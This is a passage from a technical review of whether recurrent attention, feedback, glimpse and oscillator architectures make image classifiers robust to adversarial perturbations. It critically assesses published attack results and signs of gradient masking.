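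Comparing different architectures will always leave this kind of doubt. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a better design, comparing nine ResNet-34s trained in different ways. They include an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, one trained with noise and one trained on stylised pictures. The paper gives all nine a cue-conflict test, and also examines pictures stripped of colour and texture and pictures with shuffled or rotated patches. A tester could train several copies of VMamba-T in these different ways, then attack each with long PGD runs, with and without the gradient through the step size $\Delta$. If stylised training raised VMamba's shape bias and its anagram score but left its robust accuracy near zero, texture reliance could not be the main cause of its vulnerability.

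Another experiment would take less compute because it needs no retraining. The tester computes a perturbation on an intact picture, adds it, cuts the result into 64 pieces and shuffles them, then shuffles the unaltered picture in the same way. The test includes only pictures that the network still classifies correctly when they are shuffled without the perturbation, which for VMamba-B would be about 80 percent of the set used by Malik and colleagues. If the attacked picture still fools the network after shuffling, the perturbation works through patterns small enough to fit inside a 28-pixel piece. If shuffling restores the right answer, the perturbation depended on the arrangement of the whole picture. Repeating the test with random noise of the same size as the perturbation would show how many errors come from disturbing a picture that the network could barely classify.

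## Using recurrent attention and feedback as a defence

The recurrent classifiers compared so far scan an image in a fixed order before classifying it. Some researchers have instead used recurrence to return to parts of the image or to check an initial classification against it, hoping to make the classifier harder to fool. The idea comes from human vision. People explore a scene in a series of eye movements, and the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones.

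### Fooling people who have little time

If repeated looking and feedback protect people, a very short look should make them easier to fool. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with perturbations computed on ten convolutional networks at once. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The perturbations were limited to 32/255, large enough for people to notice but too small to hide the object. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

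Most participants made more errors on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. A perturbation could cause this just by making the picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down. Most participants did worse when it was the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the two options, and people chose the attacker's target class more often than expected by chance.

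People with unlimited time generally still recognised the right object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may make people more robust, or that people may be just as vulnerable to perturbations designed for a system with feedback, whereas these were designed for feedforward networks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used a transfer attack, as researchers can't compute a brain's gradient to design perturbations for it directly. Longer viewing also gives people more visual information, apart from any effect of feedback.

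### A classifier that queries the image repeatedly

Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, built a classifier that works through a picture in several steps:

1. A ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, processes the picture once. It produces a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.
2. The model splits these numbers into 32 that serve as a key and 2,016 that serve as a value. It attaches 64 fixed numbers to both, which encode the position.
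3. An LSTM with 1,024 units turns its state into four queries, and the model compares each query with the keys at all 784 positions.
4. For each query, the model averages the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query.
5. The LSTM reads the four averages, updates its state and issues new queries. After the last step, a small network turns its state into class scores.

For a query $q$, with key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ at position $i$, the weights and the resulting average are

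$$a_i = \frac{e^{q^\top k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top k_j}}, \qquad r = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

This is soft attention, so an attacker's gradient can pass through the whole model. The LSTM starts from the same learned state for every picture, so the first four queries are always the same. In the shortest version, with two steps, only the second set of queries depends on the picture. The other versions have 4, 8 and 16 steps but the same number of weights.

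### Accuracy under targeted attack

Zoran and colleagues trained all their models adversarially on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Their main test was a targeted attack, which tries to make the network give one randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows accuracy under PGD and the share of pictures that were given the attacker's label. The last three networks were trained against a stronger attack, with 30 PGD steps instead of 10.

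| Network | Clean | 100-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | Attacker's label, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| Attention, 2 steps | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| Attention, 4 steps | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| Attention, 8 steps | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Attention, 16 steps | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152, stronger training | 63.6% | 39.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
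| Feature denoising, stronger training | 66.0% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 32.5% |
| Attention, 16 steps, stronger training | 64.6% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 24.9% |

The feature-denoising network, a convolutional network that removes noise from its feature maps, held the previous record. The attention model scored 2.7 points higher than that network and 9.9 points higher than the ResNet-152 with the same training.

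Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a defender can answer a stronger attack with more attention steps. Their results support this only up to a point. Under the 1,000-step attack, going from two attention steps to four added 4.0 points, but going from four to sixteen added only 0.7, and the model gave the attacker's label slightly more often. Under a 10,000-step attack on 2,200 pictures, the 16-step model led the 4-step one by 1.5 points. The 16-step model also needed its own training schedule, which took the answer from the fourth step at first, then the eighth, then the sixteenth.

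### Untargeted attacks and other checks

Zoran and colleagues preferred targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong label, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds, a less meaningful error. But robust accuracy normally counts any wrong label as an error, and by that standard the model is weak. Its accuracy under a 200-step untargeted attack at 16/255 was 9.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for ResNet-152 and 7.5 percent for the feature-denoising network.

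At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attention model kept 46.8 percent accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 39.7 percent. But LLR, a network trained to keep the loss close to linear around each image, reached 47.0 percent. A change in training can therefore improve robustness about as much as the attention loop did.

The supplement includes a targeted attack with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each pixel separately. After 250 steps, the strongest attention model's accuracy was 36.8 percent under Adam, compared with 46.7 percent under ordinary PGD. Switching from PGD to Adam also lowered ResNet-152's accuracy from 37.6 to 26.4 percent and the feature-denoising network's from 44.2 to 33.0 percent. The attention model's lead is evidently not specific to PGD, but the 46 percent accuracy measured with PGD was about ten points too high, even for targeted attacks. Restarting PGD from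 100 random points lowered the attention model's accuracy by only about one point.

Zoran and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, and it did less damage than PGD. They take this as evidence against gradient masking. But SPSA produced the attacker's label on only about 2 percent of pictures for every network, including ResNet-152, so it was too weak to reveal much. Plots of the loss around a picture looked smooth, which is somewhat better evidence against masking.

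In a footnote, they concede that PGD may not be the most suitable attack for a sequential model and say they used many steps because they had no better alternative. An attack designed to steer the attention maps as well might be more suitable. Ordinary PGD sometimes steered them even though it wasn't designed to. In an attack aimed at "bloodhound", some of the queries shifted from the main object to a group of branches that slightly resembled a dog.

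### Whether the loop deserves the credit

A standard ResNet-152 ends with a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Zoran and colleagues changed the network to keep a 28 by 28 grid, with 16 times as many positions, to make attention more useful. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports results for a ResNet-152 with this finer grid and no attention, so the grid could account for some of the attention model's lead.

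The grid can't account for the whole gap between the recurrent model and ResNet-152, because the versions with 2 and 16 steps have the same grid. After the weaker training, the gap is 9.2 points with 16 steps, and 4.5 of those were already present with two. Those 4.5 points could come from the grid, the attention, the LSTM or the extra output layers. The other 4.7 came with additional steps, most of them with the third and fourth.

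Testing two further models would help separate the causes of the first 4.5 points. One would average the 28-by-28 grid, as an ordinary ResNet does. The other would use attention with fixed queries and no LSTM, to show what weighted pooling achieves without recurrence.

The loop is also limited because the ResNet-152 runs only once, on the attacked image, so all 16 steps use the same disturbed features. The LSTM can give less weight to the positions that the perturbation damaged most, but it can't recompute their features.

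The 16-step model was more accurate than ResNet-152 and the feature-denoising network on a set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. A convolutional network with "squeeze and excite" blocks, a simpler form of attention without recurrence, was more accurate than all three.

### Perturbations that look like whole objects

Some attacks on the attention model produced pictures of the target class. When the attacker tried to make the model classify a wallet as a beaver, the altered picture contained a recognisable beaver's head. Other attacks produced a locomotive, a snake on the ground and a camel's head in tree bark. The same attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-152 produced at most disconnected local features of the target.

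Zoran and colleagues suggest two reasons. Attention pools information from large parts of the picture, so the gradient also spreads across the picture. The model may also attend to more places over several steps, which gives the gradient more routes. The objects tended to appear where the original picture already had something the attacker could use.

The objects that appear in some attack images may help show whether a classifier relies on local or global features. If an attacker has to draw a whole beaver, scattered patches of fur are presumably not enough to fool the model, which may depend on how the parts fit together. But the evidence is a set of selected pictures, with no count of how often objects appeared and no test of whether people could name them. Many attacks left no visible structure, even after thousands of steps. The objects were much more common midway through training,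 when the model was less robust than it later became.

Pooling over the whole picture doesn't by itself make a classifier use the arrangement of the picture's parts either. As in a BagNet, the weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so only the position codes and the ResNet's wide receptive field can carry information about layout. Shuffled pictures or visual anagrams would test whether the classifier uses layout, without requiring a new model.

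Recognisable attack images are also poor evidence of robustness. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a defence that combines several resolutions of a picture. Attacks on it also produce images that people can interpret, such as a bicycle that turns into a snake. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in the defence. Their adapted attacks cut its robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 8/255 from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100.

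### Crops and glimpses

A classifier can get a different view by looking at only part of the picture. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations for three convolutional networks, then cropped the altered pictures, enlarged the crops and classified those. Suppose the network is roughly linear near the picture, with weights $w$, and $T$ is the crop. The score is then

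$$w^\top T(x+\delta) = w^\top T(x) + w^\top T(\delta).$$

The network has learned to recognise objects at many sizes and positions, so the crop changes the first term little. But the crop also moves and stretches the perturbation, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the weights.

For AlexNet, the attack lowered top-5 accuracy from 78.4 to 0.5 percent. Cropping the image to a box that a person had drawn around the object restored it to 78.0 percent. Three crops chosen by a program that predicts which parts of a picture stand out restored it to 70.8 percent. The attack used the smallest perturbations that changed the network's answer, so even a slight change to the image could undo them. With perturbations of a fixed size, at the limit of what people could see, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

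Luo and colleagues tested an attack aimed at the crop itself, and a second, slightly shifted crop restored most of the accuracy. They concluded that the defender can always choose another crop, and suggested that a glimpse model like that of Mnih and colleagues might be more robust. In their tests, though, the defender always chose the new crop after the attacker had fixed the perturbation. An attacker who knows that the crop will vary can search for one perturbation that works on many crops.

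*Saccader* (2019) reports a direct test of glimpse models on 3,906 ImageNet pictures, with adversarial perturbations of up to 2/255. The Saccader model classifies a picture from a few patches 77 pixels wide. DRAM passes its glimpses through a ResNet and then an LSTM, and a second LSTM selects the location of the next glimpse.

| Network | Clean | SPSA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
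| DRAM | 66.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| BagNet, 77-pixel patches | 72.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Both glimpse models failed almost completely. The choice of location has no gradient, but the attacker didn't need one, because the gradient from the part of the network that classifies the glimpses was enough. The paper leaves open whether random glimpses would do better than the fixed choices it tested. It also notes that Luo and colleagues had tested only whether a perturbation made for one crop also works on another.

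Kiritani and Ono (2020), in *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks*, used random glimpses. Each glimpse is sharp in the centre and coarser towards the edge, like the eye's view. One convolutional network with an LSTM classifies the glimpses, and a second convolutional network and LSTM choose the next location. Accuracy on ImageNet was 64.8 percent with ten glimpses, averaged over 20 runs.

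The paper's results don't support its title. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, PGD with a budget of 2/255 fooled the model on 436 of the 498 pictures it had classified correctly, so robust accuracy was 6.2 percent of the 1,000 pictures sampled. On pictures at their original size, the attack succeeded on 269 of 559, which leaves 29.0 percent.

The higher figure may be due to randomness. A glimpse takes a fixed number of samples whatever the picture's size, so in a large picture it skips many of the pixels far from its centre. A perturbation fitted to one random series of glimpses may then miss the pixels that the next series samples. Kiritani and Ono used only the gradient of the classifying part and don't mention averaging it over several runs. They found that smaller attack steps raised the success rate.

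### Feedback that reconstructs the input

A feedback network compares its answer with what it received. Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, added a reverse pathway to a convolutional network and called the result CNN-F. After a first pass, the reverse pathway starts from the class scores and generates the features that a picture with those scores should have. The network then moves its actual features part of the way towards the generated ones and classifies again:

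$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\,(g_{t+1} - h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ denotes the picture's features, $g_{t+1}$ the generated features and $\eta$ a step size. A perturbation that fits no class should fade over the repetitions, but the feedback could also reinforce a wrong first guess.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, CNN-F resisted attacks better than the same network without feedback, even without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues then combined feedback with adversarial training. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a network with two rounds of feedback. An attack on the "first pass" leaves out the feedback, while one on the "whole loop" includes it.

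| Network | Clean | PGD, first pass | PGD, whole loop | SPSA, whole loop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | – |
| CNN-F, last answer | 78.7% | 48.9% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| CNN-F, average answer | 80.3% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 58.8% | 67.1% |

Against the most successful attack on each network, feedback raised robust accuracy by 6.6 points, from 42.3 to 48.9 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the gain was at most 2.5 points.

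The attack on the whole loop did 6 points less damage to the average answer than the attack on the first pass, although it has more information and so should do at least as much. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole-loop attack is weaker. They attribute this to the depth of the unrolled network and to activation rules with no usable derivative, which the attack has to approximate. Athalye and colleagues list both among the causes of gradient masking.

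On the network without feedback, accuracy was 24 points lower under PGD than under SPSA, which shows how much good gradients help an attack. When the attacks targeted CNN-F's whole feedback loop, PGD's advantage was only 2 to 4 points. The gradients through the feedback were evidently poor, and an attack with better ones might remove the 6.6-point gain. The gain may also come from training, because CNN-F was trained with an additional loss that pulled the features generated for an attacked picture towards those of the clean one.

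### Extra computation at test time

A recurrent classifier can use more computation on a picture before answering by taking more attention steps or feedback rounds. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists several ways for image models to use more computation without a recurrent classifier, including voting over many noisy copies of the picture, removing noise with a diffusion model before classification, and training further on the test picture itself.

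The number of steps can matter in two recent defences for models that match pictures with text. *TAME* (2026) adjusts the model's prompts for each test picture. Under a 100-step PGD attack, a single adjustment raised average accuracy by 15 to 26 points, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Most of the benefit came from that first step, though further steps still helped on ImageNet. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a "counterattack" that the defender runs on the incoming picture, and recommends at most three steps if the attack is unknown. It also warns that attackers can adapt to test-time defences and get round them. Tests of these defences therefore have to give the attacker access to the defender's extra steps.

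The most striking recent claims concern a network that is recurrent in a stricter sense. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, replaced ordinary units with oscillators, which are short vectors of length one that turn at each step. With two numbers per vector, an oscillator resembles the hand of a clock. The update is

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big[x_i + \gamma\Big(\Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i + \textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\Big)\Big]$$

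The matrix $\Omega_i$ gives the oscillator its own rotation, $c_i$ pulls it in a direction set by the image, and the learned weights $J_{ij}$ let other oscillators pull on it. $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of the pull that turns the vector, $\Pi$ resets its length to one, and $\gamma$ is the step size. In the image classifiers, at least some of the connections between oscillators are convolutions.

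The convolutional version of the oscillator network, trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, kept 58.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, while a ResNet-18 fell to zero. Because the oscillators start in random positions, the attack averaged its gradients over several runs.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained an oscillator-based network without labels to predict one altered view of a picture from another, then trained it further with labels. It reached 86.8 percent accuracy on clean images and 76.6 percent under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Salvatore and colleagues measured 71 percent for one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in their study, although the attacks differed. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same pretraining scored 0.2 percent under attack, so the pretraining alone doesn't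 produce the robustness. Habibi and colleagues suggest that when a perturbation disturbs only some of the oscillators, their neighbours can pull them back into alignment.

One of Habibi and colleagues' own tests shows that 76.6 percent is too high. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without access to the oscillators, lowered the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.6 percent, which is more than the full-access attack lowered it. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the figure further. They also argue that the gradients are informative, because AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But the ResNet-50 result shows that AutoAttack missed many errors that perturbations can cause.

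The drop is also suspiciously large. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only about one point to perturbations from an ordinarily trained network, while the oscillator network lost 16. The oscillator network's real robust accuracy could be far below 70 percent. An obvious next attack would start PGD from the transferred perturbations and average over many more than 20 random starting states.

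Habibi and colleagues found that training this network with five oscillator updates per block instead of three lowered clean accuracy from 86.8 to 65.4 percent and accuracy under attack from 76.6 to 54.1 percent. Keeping three updates but representing each oscillator with four numbers instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.1 percent but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.03 percent. Repeated updates alone therefore give no protection.
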